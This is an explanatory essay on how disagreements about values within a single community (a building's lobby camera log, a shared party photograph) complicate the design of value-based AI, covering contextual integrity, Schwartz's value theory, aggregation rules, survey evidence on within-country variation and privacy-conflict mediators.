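# Conflicting moral preferences within one community and the design of value-based AI

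## What it means for values to conflict within one community

Value-based AI design means building AI systems whose choices follow human values such as privacy, honesty or fairness. Designers either write the values down in advance or have the system learn them from what people say and do. The values usually belong to a community of people who live under shared rules or use a shared system, such as a country, a workplace, a household or the users of one service. Members of a community often agree on which values matter but disagree about what to do, so a designer who tries to follow "the community's values" has no single set to follow.

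Some writing on the subject places the disagreement between regions. In *AI value alignment*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Larsen and Virginia Dignum observe that some countries put individual privacy first while others stress collective security, and they advise developers to adapt each system to its cultural and legal setting. That advice works for a company with customers in two countries but does little for neighbours in the same building who disagree. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Frank Dignum (2025) point out that consensus is not guaranteed even within a single community.

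### The log of a lobby camera

In a hypothetical building of forty flats, software turns footage from a lobby camera into a log of who came in or went out, and when. The residents must choose one of three arrangements: every resident may read the log, only the building's staff may read it, or the software keeps no log. An accountant on the second floor has lost three parcels this year and wants the log open to all residents. A nurse on the fourth floor wants no log because she works nights, and an open log would let every household see when her flat is empty.

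Privacy and transparency matter to both of them. Each is a value, something a person considers important across many situations. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, define values as desirable goals that vary in importance and guide people's lives. The accountant's judgment about this log is a moral preference, which is narrower than a value because it judges one option morally better than another in a given situation. In reaching it, he accepts a loss of privacy to gain transparency, which is a value trade-off. His value system consists of his values and their order or weights.

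*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) mentions that some researchers describe a value system with numbers, while others give only the order of its values. The order alone carries less information. From it, the building's committee could learn that the nurse puts privacy above transparency, but not whether a shorter log, or one without names, would persuade her. For that they would need a value weight, a number that stands for how much a consideration counts in her choices.

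### Why the neighbours disagree

The accountant and the nurse might agree on every fact about the camera, use every word in the same sense and see the lobby as the same sort of place. They could still vote differently because she gives privacy more weight than he does. Their disagreement would then be purely about values, and more information might not resolve it.

But neighbours often mean different things by the same word. For the accountant, transparency means that residents can read the log. A retired teacher on the ground floor also argues for transparency, but she votes for staff-only access because to her it means a public rule on who may open the log and a record of each time somebody does. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a factory that pollutes a region and brings it jobs. One person defends the factory and another opposes it, and both appeal to the good of the community.

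A single score for "security" would group together people with quite different worries. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, the psychologists Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) distinguish personal security, which is safety for oneself, from societal security, which is order and stability in society. In a study they cite from Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal security did not.

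Some of the dispute is about facts. The accountant believes that an open log will stop the thefts. If the parcels go missing because a courier leaves them next door, he is wrong, and a month of checking would show it. The nurse believes that a burglar could see the log through a careless neighbour. That can be checked too, though less easily.

People can also interpret the same setting differently. One resident sees the lobby as an extension of the street, where anyone may notice anyone else, while another sees it as the outermost room of her home. They can agree on everything the camera does and still disagree about which rules apply to it.

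People may vote for "no log" because they give privacy a heavy weight, because they understand "transparency" in a sense the ballot left out, because of what they believe about burglars, or because of what they think a lobby is. A system that has only the votes cannot tell these reasons apart. Evidence can settle the disagreement about burglars, a better question can clear up the meaning of "transparency", and the disagreement about the lobby calls for an argument about norms. Only the difference in weights is left for a rule that balances one person against another. Designers who convert every vote into a weight will balance many disagreements that they could have resolved.

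### Privacy as appropriate flow

The argument about norms draws on a well-developed theory called contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) used it to argue that surveillance can violate privacy even in public places. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes it as a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

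Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that a flow of personal information respects privacy when it follows the legitimate norms of its setting, such as health care, education or the workplace. Nissenbaum therefore rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy. Checking a flow against a norm requires identifying five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it passes. Nissenbaum calls a condition of this kind, such as consent, confidentiality or a judge's warrant, the transmission principle.

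All five matter in the lobby. Before the camera, a neighbour could see the nurse leave for work, but the nurse could also see the neighbour. The camera ends that reciprocity. Nissenbaum makes this point in reply to a defence of video cameras, and it also answers anyone who claims that the open log changes nothing. The log changes the recipient as well, from whoever happened to be standing there to forty households, and it turns one glimpse into a record of months.

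The theory also explains how one person can want both privacy and transparency without contradiction. Voters expect the government not to know how they voted, but expect to know how their representatives voted. Building owners expect tenants to give details of their finances. Nissenbaum holds that disclosures such as representatives' votes to voters and tenants' finances to building owners involve no loss of privacy, because these flows of information are appropriate. So the nurse can demand the building's accounts and a list of staff who have opened the log, while objecting to a record of her own movements.

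Some apparent trade-offs disappear this way. Larsen and Dignum describe a hospital system that has to explain its diagnoses to earn trust, although detailed information can raise privacy concerns. They suggest making the algorithm transparent and encrypting the sensitive data. This works to the extent that the two values apply to different information. In the lobby, they apply to the same entries in the same log, so redescribing the conflict doesn't remove it.

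In two large survey experiments, Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum showed people short descriptions of information practices and varied the details. Respondents cared about all five elements, and the results supported the view that different people will read an incomplete description in different ways. A committee that asks "Should the log be open?" leaves out who could read it, whether it would include names, how long it would stay open, and after what kind of incident. Some of the disagreement that a quick poll found in the building could therefore come from people reading the question differently.

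Nissenbaum's theory offers less guidance on a new camera, because few settled norms apply to it. She starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, then compares them with the new practice on three grounds: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. But she admits that these purposes are often contentious. People who agree that health care exists to relieve pain and cure disease may still disagree over whether prevention matters more than cure. Residents can likewise disagree about whether a lobby is mainly for safety or for coming home unobserved.

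She also anticipates the objection that established norms are simply the ones that suit the powerful, and replies only that she hopes careful evaluation will expose such cases. The objection has some force where a landlord chose the camera before anyone asked the tenants. The committee can use the theory to work out what it needs to specify, but how much each purpose should count remains open.

### Which values pull against each other

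In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Schwartz arranges ten broad types of values in a circle that shows which ones tend to clash. In order, they are self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a wedge), benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), which is next to self-direction.

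Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle share a motive, so an act that serves one tends to serve the other. Personal success, for example, usually helps with social standing. Values on opposite sides compete. Pursuing one's own success gets in the way of helping others, and seeking novelty undermines tradition. Schwartz sums up these oppositions in two axes: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. He reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations, though individuals differ in the importance they give each value, and surveys are needed to measure how much they differ within one country.

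The circle also helps to predict which side people will take. Schwartz examined how more than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey of 2002–3 responded to the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement tended to be lower among people who stressed tradition and conformity and higher among those who stressed universalism and hedonism.

Neither privacy nor transparency appears among the 45 single values that Schwartz and Bardi list under the ten types, so someone has to decide which type each belongs to. If the nurse wants to come and go without accounting for herself, her privacy belongs with self-direction, which lies across the circle from the security the accountant wants. If she fears burglars, they both want security, and a parcel locker might satisfy them both.

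Schwartz (2022) notes that people pursue opposed values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, though not in a single act. A committee ruling on a single log has less room to alternate between values, but it can still do so to some extent. For example, staff could open the log to residents for two days after each reported theft and keep it closed otherwise. In Nissenbaum's terms, this would change the transmission principle.

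### Values without a common scale

The circle describes people's priorities. Whether some priorities are correct, and whether all values fit on one scale, are philosophical questions. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin argued for value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine values, that some of them conflict, and that no way of life could realise them all in full. If Berlin is right, the committee could make the best possible decision and still give up something that mattered.

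In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual argument that such options exist relies on a small improvement. Suppose a resident finds an open log neither better nor worse than no log. Staff then offer to delete entries after 29 days instead of 30. She agrees that this makes the open log slightly better, but she remains as undecided as before. If the two options had been equal, the improvement should have made her prefer the open log, so they were not equal.

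Raz thinks such cases show that the comparison fails. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), thinks it can succeed, because two options can stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". John Broome has defended a more deflationary reading, on which "better than" is just vague in borderline cases.

The obvious reply to all three is that people trade such values off anyway. The residents will vote, and the result will decide whether the software keeps a log. Schwartz's account of how values guide behaviour includes trade-offs among competing values. Anyone who observes enough of a resident's choices can compute a rate at which that resident gives up privacy for transparency.

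This seems good enough for building a system. It does not refute Raz or Chang, since a person can choose between two options without finding either better, and the computed rate may only summarise choices that could easily have gone the other way. In practice, a pairwise comparison (a question about which of two options a person prefers) usually forces an undecided resident to pick one, and her pick then looks the same in the data as a conviction. Designers could easily offer "I can't say" as an answer.

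When residents disagree, some of them may still be mistaken. A resident who thinks that the software recognises thieves may be wrong about the software. A resident who gives no weight to the nurse's safety may be morally wrong, and the disagreement between the two is no evidence against that. Berlin denied that pluralism turned values into a matter of taste. Agreement does not prove that people are right either, since thirty-nine households could be wrong about the fortieth. A rule that combines the residents' preferences may produce a decision that is fair, or one that people will tolerate, but showing that the decision is also right requires a separate argument.

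### From values to a decision

A value-based system has to choose an action even when people's values conflict. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the preparation into three steps: identify the values relevant to the decision, estimate how each person ranks them, and combine the individual value systems into one for the group. The system must then act on the result. Tzeng and Dignum find difficulties at every stage.

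Identifying the values means deciding whose values to look at. Tzeng and Dignum list the direct users, the people who deploy the system, the people affected by its decisions, the wider population, vulnerable groups and policymakers. In the lobby, that would include couriers, cleaners and guests, who appear in the log but have no vote. Liscio and colleagues find ready-made lists of human values too generic for practical use. They add that priorities change with the situation. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic.

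It is hard to estimate how much weight each person gives to each value, because what people say can differ from what they do. Liscio and colleagues warn that questionnaires often yield hypothetical answers that do not match real behaviour, so they prefer to infer priorities from people's choices and the reasons they give for them. But choices can also mislead. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who prizes honesty and transparency but, on a manager's instruction, withholds information from a client during a negotiation. A system that observed only that negotiation would misjudge the employee's values.

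Combining the estimates is called aggregation, a term that covers any rule for turning many people's preferences into one decision or ranking. In an invented example, each arrangement gets a score from 0 to 10 on privacy and another on transparency. If a person gives privacy a weight of *w* and transparency a weight of 1 − *w*, the arrangement's total for that person is *w* × privacy + (1 − *w*) × transparency.

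| Arrangement | Privacy | Transparency | Accountant (*w* = 0.3) | Nurse (*w* = 0.7) | Average (*w* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all residents | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Staff only | 7 | 5 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| No log | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

The average weights favour the staff-only option, which may be a fine compromise because it is both residents' second choice. But neither resident holds those average weights. Liscio and colleagues worry that where people cluster around different value systems, a single consensus may represent nobody, so they recommend computing several. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up the idea and estimates a separate value system for each group. This helps when every group can have its own version of a service, but the residents share a single lobby camera.

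The choice of rule is a value judgment in its own right. Liscio and colleagues describe a utilitarian rule, which picks the value system closest to the majority, and an egalitarian rule, which keeps the most distant person as close as possible. Take nine residents with *w* = 0.3 and one with *w* = 0.9. The utilitarian rule stays at 0.3 and opens the log. The egalitarian rule moves to the midpoint, 0.6, and gives staff only. If the lone resident exaggerates and reports 1.0, the midpoint becomes 0.65 and the same rule now gives no log at all. Liscio and colleagues warn of exactly this weakness: under an egalitarian rule one false report can change the outcome significantly. (Voting has paradoxes of its own, which matter for the distribution of donated food.)

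Suppose the system finds that the nurse's value system is far from the building's. Liscio and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a citizen called Amber takes part in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, the system may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the group. The designers would need to return to a different step in each case. Liscio and colleagues propose that a software agent ask her about particular choices, such as why she voted for one proposal, and they accept that she may still turn out to differ from the group.

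Designers can build agreed weights into a system as rules or as a utility function, and both have problems. Tzeng and Dignum regard rules, such as "staff may open the log only after a reported theft", as transparent and consistent, but someone must decide in advance which value takes priority in each conflict, and rules tend to ignore differences between people. A utility function is a formula that scores the options, as the table does. It handles trade-offs but deals poorly with exceptions and with behaviour over time. For example, a person who drives to work in a storm and gives up a weekend car trip to compensate has kept to his environmental values over the month, though not on the day.

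The weightier value also does not always favor the better act. In another of Tzeng and Dignum's examples, a parent takes the children to school by bicycle for the sake of the environment and arrives late at a meeting. The delay reduces the parent's motivation to support a company environmental policy, which would have done far more good than avoiding one car ride. Checking the finished system is no easier, because Tzeng and Dignum leave open what correct alignment would look like, and because people's values change after the designers have measured them, as do the tenants in a building.

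## How much people in the same country differ in their values

Psychologists who compare people's answers to questionnaires about values find that two people from the same country typically differ almost as much as two people from different countries. Adapting an AI system to each country, as Larsen and Dignum advise, would therefore not prevent most value conflicts.

### Three surveys

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets. Each came from a different questionnaire, so a quirk in one questionnaire was unlikely to produce the whole result.

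| Questionnaire | Who answered | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples | 19 (all European) | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

Respondents to the Schwartz Value Survey rate more than fifty values as guiding principles in their own lives. The scale runs from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Respondents to the Portrait Values Questionnaire read short descriptions of fictional people and say how much each person resembles them. The World Values Survey is a long-running international survey that also covers politics, religion and much else.

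Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims about culture determining values are wrong. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites Fischer and Schwartz's estimate that, on average, a person's country accounts for only 2–12% of the variance in values between individuals.

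### What the percentage means

Variance measures how widely scores spread, as the average squared distance from the overall mean. Part of it comes from the spread of countries' averages around the overall mean, and the rest comes from the spread of individuals around their own country's average. The percentage is the first part divided by the total.

Suppose countries account for 10% of the variance in how people rate security. Set the total variance at 1, so that 0.1 lies between countries and 0.9 within them. The expected squared difference between two random people is the sum of their variances:

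- two people from the same country: 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8
- two people from different countries: 1 + 1 = 2.0

The square roots are about 1.34 and 1.41, so the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two compatriots is about 95% of that between two people from different countries. At the ends of the range Hanel and colleagues give, it would be 99% if countries account for 2% of the variance and 94% if they account for 12%. Countries would have to account for 75% of the variance for compatriots to differ half as much as people from different countries.

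Country averages can still differ visibly. One country's average rating of security might be one standard deviation above the mean of all country averages, and another's one standard deviation below. If scores in both countries follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower-scoring country will still rate security higher than a random person from the higher-scoring one about 32% of the time.

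Some researchers nevertheless regard nations as strong cultural units. Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), cited in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), argue that nations matter more than demographic groups within a country or religions that cross borders. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because country averages are much easier to tell apart than individual people. With 1,000 respondents per country in the example above, the sampling error of a country's average would be about 0.03, while the averages would spread by about 0.32. A researcher could rank the countries with some confidence but still infer very little about one person's values from their nationality.

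The percentage shows where differences lie but not how large they are. If nearly everyone on earth rated honesty 6 or 7, most of that small variance could still lie within countries. Fischer and Schwartz report high consensus that values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence are highly important, so people in the same country don't disagree about everything.

Careless or changeable answers also count as differences between individuals. If a quarter of the within-country variance in the example were noise of this kind, the countries' share of the real variance would rise only from 10% to about 13%. Fischer and Schwartz considered two other possible sources of error in the questionnaires and ruled out both as explanations of their results. People may rate themselves against their neighbours, so that a fairly obedient person in a very obedient country calls himself average, which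 would shrink the gap between countries. People in some countries may also use the top of any scale more freely.

### Similar averages, different people

Schwartz and Bardi seem to have found the opposite, since they describe a surprisingly wide consensus about the order of values. They averaged the ratings for each of the ten types of value in Schwartz's theory, first in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. Benevolence came first, then self-direction and universalism (tied), security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. They did the same with school teachers from 56 nations and college students from 54. In 83% of the samples, the ratings correlated at 0.80 or more with the average across nations, where 1 is a perfect match.

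Some of the 13 samples were narrow. The Chinese sample was 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and the South African sample was 249 employed white people in Midrand. The teachers' order was almost identical to that of the 13 nations, so the choice of people is less likely to have produced the pattern, although teachers and students have more schooling than the general public.

The two findings are compatible because people can differ widely around the same average. For example, two countries might have ten people each, all of whom rate benevolence 6 and power 1. In each country, five people rate security 2 and the other five rate it 6. Both countries then have the same average ranking: benevolence (6), security (4), power (1). None of the variance is between the countries. Yet within each country, half the people rate security as highly as benevolence, half rate it just above power, and nobody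 rates it 4.

When countries' averages are close together, most of the differences between people have to lie within countries. Schwartz and Bardi write that individuals within a society have quite different priorities. Benevolence ranks first on average nearly everywhere, but a designer shouldn't use that average to fill in an absent resident's vote. Inferring one person's values from a group's average would be an ecological fallacy, which Li and Zettler warn against in a review of research on personality and culture.

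### Where a person's country tells more

In Fischer and Schwartz's data, only conformity values, such as obedience and self-discipline, came close to the traditional picture of culture as a system of shared meanings. In that picture, people in the same country agree with each other and differ from people elsewhere.

Countries also differ more in some matters that values questionnaires leave out than they do in values. *Cross-cultural differences in a global "Survey of World Views"* reports how 8,883 people in 33 countries answered questions from measures of nearly 50 variables. The largest differences between countries concerned religion, family roles and living arrangements, ethnonationalism and behaviour that follows regular norms. Differences in values, which cross-cultural psychologists have emphasised more, were not among the largest. Almost all the respondents were college students,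 who may resemble each other across countries more than older people do. Still, the result suggests that a person's country is a reasonable basis for a first guess about whether adult children there live with their parents, but a poor basis for guessing how much freedom that person would give up for security.

Many people nevertheless believe that other groups' values are very different from their own. Hanel and colleagues mention a survey in which three quarters of Ontarians felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from theirs. One explanation they offer is that people mistake differences in the behaviour others associate with a value for differences in the value itself. Turkish respondents, for example, value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less.

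Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, mostly students, to describe situations in which a given value mattered. The typical behaviours differed between countries in several cases, but they also varied widely within each country. In a second study, 677 participants could match behaviours to the right values even when the examples came only from another country. So people can recognise a foreigner's example of a value that they would be unlikely to think of themselves. The variation within each country means that the same can happen between neighbours.

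### Culture in institutions, and types of people

If people in the same country don't share values, it is unclear what a national culture is. Schwartz addressed this problem in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* (2014) by proposing that a society's culture is the value system that underlies and justifies how its institutions work. Culture in this sense lies outside individuals. Institutions only partly shape people's beliefs, values and behaviour, so a society can have a common culture even if its members agree little about values.

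If a country's law makes every tax return public, transparency is part of that country's culture in Schwartz's sense, even if half the citizens dislike the law. On this view, a designer who wants to respect national culture should look at institutions such as privacy law or the rules of a profession, which are at least easier to identify than the values of millions of people. But institutions leave many choices open. If the law permits a lobby log but doesn't specify who may read it, the national culture won't settle the residents' dispute.

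Schwartz still defends inferring what a culture emphasizes from the combined values of its members. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, object that averages don't reliably show which values go together or clash within individual members of a culture. They propose counting how often particular priorities occur. In the imaginary country of ten people, the average rating for security is 4, which nobody gave, while a count would show two groups of five.

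Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, also describe countries by the mixture of people in them. They gave about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey of 2017–2022 a score on each of Schwartz's ten types, and used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar profiles. They distinguish five types of person:

| Type | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% |
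| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute national differences to varying proportions of these types. A Curious Idealist may then have more in common with Curious Idealists abroad than with a Driven Achiever in the same country. If so, a company would do better to offer five versions of a service everywhere than to build one version for each country.

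But the division into five types is somewhat arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues describe the respondents as a broad and densely connected mass, so the borders between types depend partly on how the method divides people. The labels are also unreliable, since the text describes Curious Idealists as high in stimulation and self-direction, while the accompanying table ranks power, universalism and conformity first for them. The finding that countries contain the same kinds of people in different mixtures is more useful, and the small share of variance between countries would lead us to expect it.

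### How well language models match individual Europeans

Zhang and colleagues also put survey questions to 106 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and found that the advanced ones gave a much narrower range of answers than people do. A narrow set of answers will suit some people better than others. Wightman and colleagues examined which people it suits better, and whether that depends more on country or social position.

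The researchers used the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek each of the survey's questions about values and opinions 20 times, and took each model's most common answer. For each question, the match between a person and a model is 1 minus the distance between their answers divided by the number of options. If a person chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the match is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's alignment score for a model is the average match over all the questions that every model answered.

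The models matched people more closely if they were richer, better educated or non-religious. Averaged over the ten models, the gap between the highest-scoring country, Sweden, and the lowest, Bulgaria, was about 0.09. The widest gap within any one socio-demographic factor was about 0.05, which separated Protestants from Muslim and Eastern Orthodox respondents. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country roughly the same social mix, the spread of country averages hardly changed, so differences in social mix did not explain the gaps between countries.

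Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, and 15–22% in most models. This was at least as much as 15 socio-demographic factors, including education, income and religion, explained together. Country and socio-demographics combined explained 27.8% to 42.8%, more than either did alone. More than half of the variation remained unexplained, so two people with the same nationality and similar backgrounds could still get quite different scores.

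These shares are larger than the 2–12% from Fischer and Schwartz, but they measure something different. An alignment score records only how far a person's answer is from a model's, not the direction. If the model answers 3 on a five-point scale, a person who answers 1 and a person who answers 5 both score 0.6, although their answers are at opposite ends of the scale.

The share that country explains also depends on the choice of questions. It fell sharply for most models when Wightman and colleagues kept only the 21 questions from the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They suggest that the wider set of questions partly picks up a country's political climate and media. They also warn about relying on the narrower set, because people with identical abstract values can hold opposite opinions on practical matters.

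### What a rating leaves out

Schwartz and Bardi argue that people do more than pay lip service to the values they endorse in questionnaires. Ratings from the Schwartz Value Survey are related to behaviour in the ways researchers had predicted, including voting, consumer purchases, religious observance and the choice of a medical specialty. Evidence from Finland and Israel also indicates that the wish to look good does not distort the ratings. This is a fair defence of the survey as a measure of broad priorities, but a correlation across thousands of people leaves room for many exceptions. When a committee is deciding about one building's lobby, several people in the building may be among those exceptions.

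Respondents to the Schwartz Value Survey rate each value separately, so they can rate two conflicting values highly. Schwartz and Bardi note that most ratings fall between somewhat important and very important, because people generally regard values as desirable.

Suppose two residents both rate freedom 6 and family security 5, but one would accept the lobby log if it prevented a single burglary in ten years, while the other would refuse it even if it prevented one every year. The survey misses this disagreement because a one-point difference on its scale does not measure how much freedom a person would exchange for a given amount of security. To find that out, somebody has to describe the log to each resident, say how many burglaries it would prevent, and change the number until the resident's answer changes.

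## Shared photographs and shared assistants: when one action affects several people

People won't answer a series of questions like that for every photograph a friend wants to post. Researchers who study photo sharing have instead tried to estimate how strongly people feel by using information a social network already has, mainly their privacy settings and how close they are to each other.

In a hypothetical example, Ines has a photograph of herself, Rob and Yusuf at a party, all holding drinks. She wants to post it for all their friends, and Rob agrees, but Yusuf says nobody else should see it. His family believes he gave up alcohol last year, and his aunt is one of his contacts. Hiding the photograph from his aunt would be enough for him, but asking for that would reveal the reason, so he asks for more than he needs. This is a multi-party privacy conflict, in which several people have a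 stake in the same item and disagree about who may see it.

### Uploader, majority or veto

*Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such and Criado, 2015) points out that on most social networks the uploader decides how a photograph is shared. Ines would get her way, and Yusuf could only remove his name from the photograph or ask her to take it down, perhaps after his aunt had seen it.

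A majority vote gives the same result, because Ines and Rob outvote Yusuf. It counts their mild wish to share as much as his strong wish not to. Friends usually consider how strongly each person feels. Such and Criado describe a photograph in which one of three friends is clearly drunk. The other two want to post it, but would probably drop the idea if he objected.

Under a veto, one objection keeps a viewer out. That protects Yusuf, but it also blocks sharing that nobody would mind. In another of Such and Criado's examples, Alice and Bob pose in front of a monument, and each lets all their own friends see the picture. Charlie is Alice's friend but barely knows Bob, so Bob's settings exclude him. Bob would hardly care if Charlie saw the picture, but under a veto his setting would count as a firm refusal.

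All these rules use each person's yes or no, but not how much the answer matters to them. To account for this, some researchers proposed auctions in which users bid credits they had earned by sharing. Such and Criado object that people may find the bidding hard to understand, and that anyone with enough saved credits could impose decisions on the others.

### A negotiation with numbers

*Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media* (Such and Rovatsos, 2014) gives each of two users a software agent that bargains on the user's behalf. Each user's policy consists of a minimum closeness and a list of exceptions. In the paper's example, which rates closeness from 0 to 10, the first user would show a photograph to contacts rated 5 or above, and the second to contacts rated 4 or above. They agree about two contacts and disagree about two others, whom the first user rates 4 and 1 and the second rates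 7 and 4.

The agents can let in both disputed contacts, either one, or neither. Each agent assigns a lower value to outcomes that move its user's threshold further or require more exceptions. Letting in only the contact rated 4 and 7 would move each user's threshold by one point and require no exceptions. Letting in both would move the first user's threshold from 5 to 1.

The number of possible outcomes doubles with each disputed contact, so twenty disputed contacts allow more than a million. Such and Rovatsos therefore developed shortcuts that search only the promising outcomes. One was fast enough for a real social network and came close to the best result.

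The agents settle on an outcome through what Such and Rovatsos call a one-step negotiation protocol. In the textbook version, both agents make a proposal at the same time, and the proposal with the larger product of the two users' utilities wins. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone. The same rule can be tried on the three friends, with invented utilities from 0 to 10:

| Who else may see the photograph | Ines | Rob | Yusuf | Sum | Product |
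|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All their friends | 10 | 7 | 1 | 18 | 70 |
| Only friends all three have in common | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 |
| Nobody | 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 16 |

Yusuf's aunt isn't a common friend, so he can accept the middle option. Ines's agent could propose "all their friends", but that proposal would lose as soon as another agent proposed the middle option. Adding the utilities would have put "all their friends" ahead by one point. Multiplying them puts the middle option ahead because the product falls steeply when anyone's utility is very low.

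The rule also rewards exaggeration. If Yusuf gives the first two options a utility of 0, both products become 0 and "nobody" wins with 16. The rule therefore works only if people report their utilities honestly or the numbers come from another source. Such and Rovatsos derive them from closeness, which they regard as the best predictor of whether someone will share an item with another person. That approach suits Yusuf poorly, because he is close to the person he most wants to keep out.

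### A mediator that estimates who will give way

Such and Criado replace the bargaining agents with one mediator, a program that reads everyone's settings and proposes a decision about each disputed viewer. It estimates how willing each person is to change their preferred answer, using closeness on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 5 (best friend).

Part of the estimate is sensitivity, *S*. The mediator calculates it by averaging, across the user's groups of contacts, how close a contact must be to see the item. A strict policy suggests a sensitive photograph. The other part is importance, *I*, the gap between the closeness threshold for the disputed viewer's group and that viewer's own closeness. Suppose Alice invites all her friends to an event except her close friend Charlie, because it is his surprise party. The threshold is 1 and Charlie's closeness is 5, so the gap is 4 and the mediator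 treats his exclusion as important. A measure like this can also detect Yusuf's wish to exclude his aunt.

Willingness is then

*W* = ½ × [(5 − *I*)/(5 + *I*) + (5 − *S*)/(5 + *S*)]

and anything above 0.5 counts as high. In Such and Criado's worked example, Alice shares a photograph with friends at closeness 4 and 2 but not with Eve, at closeness 1. The threshold is 2, so *S* = 2 and *I* = 1, and *W* = ½ × (4/6 + 3/7), or about 0.55. The mediator predicts that Alice would give way. Bob wants Eve included because she is his best friend, and his willingness to leave her out is only 0.34. Eve therefore gets to see the photograph. Over Frank, a distant friend of Bob's, Alice scores 0.43 and Bob 0.71, so Bob gives way and Frank is left out.

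(The printed figures for Bob seem to treat his two groups of contacts as one. With two groups, the formula gives 0.38 and 0.67, which leads to the same decisions.)

The mediator turns these estimates into decisions as follows:

- If everyone is willing to change, the majority decides, and the uploader gets an extra vote in a tie.
- If the unwilling people are all on one side, that side gets its way.
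- If there are unwilling people on both sides, the viewer is kept out.

The last rule rests on earlier findings that people generally don't want to harm their friends by sharing.

Yusuf lets nobody see the photograph, so his *S* is 5. The second fraction is then 0, *W* can't exceed 0.5, and the mediator counts him as unwilling whoever the viewer is. He therefore always wins, as does anyone else who chooses the strictest setting, including a person who sets everything to private out of habit. The mediator is more flexible than a veto only for people with moderate settings.

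To test the mediator, Such and Criado asked 50 people to imagine themselves in ten photographs each. Participants chose who should see the photograph, learned that others in it disagreed about one particular viewer, and said whether they would give way. Across the 500 cases, the mediator's predictions matched their answers most often, followed by the simple rules of veto, majority voting and uploader's choice. Even among imagined friends, the mediator predicted a refusal to give way in 217 cases.

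The other people in these photographs were invented, and participants lost nothing by giving way to them. A mediator that correctly predicts what people will concede may also still be unfair. Someone may give way because refusing a friend is awkward, and the mediator will then give that person less. Such and Criado let any user reject the proposal and negotiate by hand, though they also suggest that users could choose to accept every proposal automatically.

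### Adding values and an explanation

The mediator has information about how strict Yusuf's settings are but not about what he values. *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) argues that his values should matter, because people in these conflicts often consider how a decision affects others as well as what they gain from it. In ELVIRA, every user has an agent, and the agents cooperate to find an audience for the photograph.

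Each agent computes a utility, *u*, from who would see the photograph and how close those viewers are to its user. It also computes a value score, *v*, from the user's ranking of the four broad directions on Schwartz's circle of values. Mosca and Such translate each direction into something a person can do in a sharing conflict:

| Direction | How an audience promotes it |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | It is a compromise that was nobody's first choice |
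| Conservation | It is the most private option |
| Self-transcendence | It is what another person wanted |
| Self-enhancement | It is what the user wanted, or gives the user a better utility |

The user's first-ranked direction is worth 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The agent adds the points if an audience promotes the direction and subtracts them if the audience goes against it. If Rob ranks self-transcendence first and openness to change second, an audience that promotes the first, goes against the second and doesn't affect the other two gets *v* = 4 − 3 = 1. Each user's agent multiplies *u* by *v*, and the uploader's agent adds up the results.

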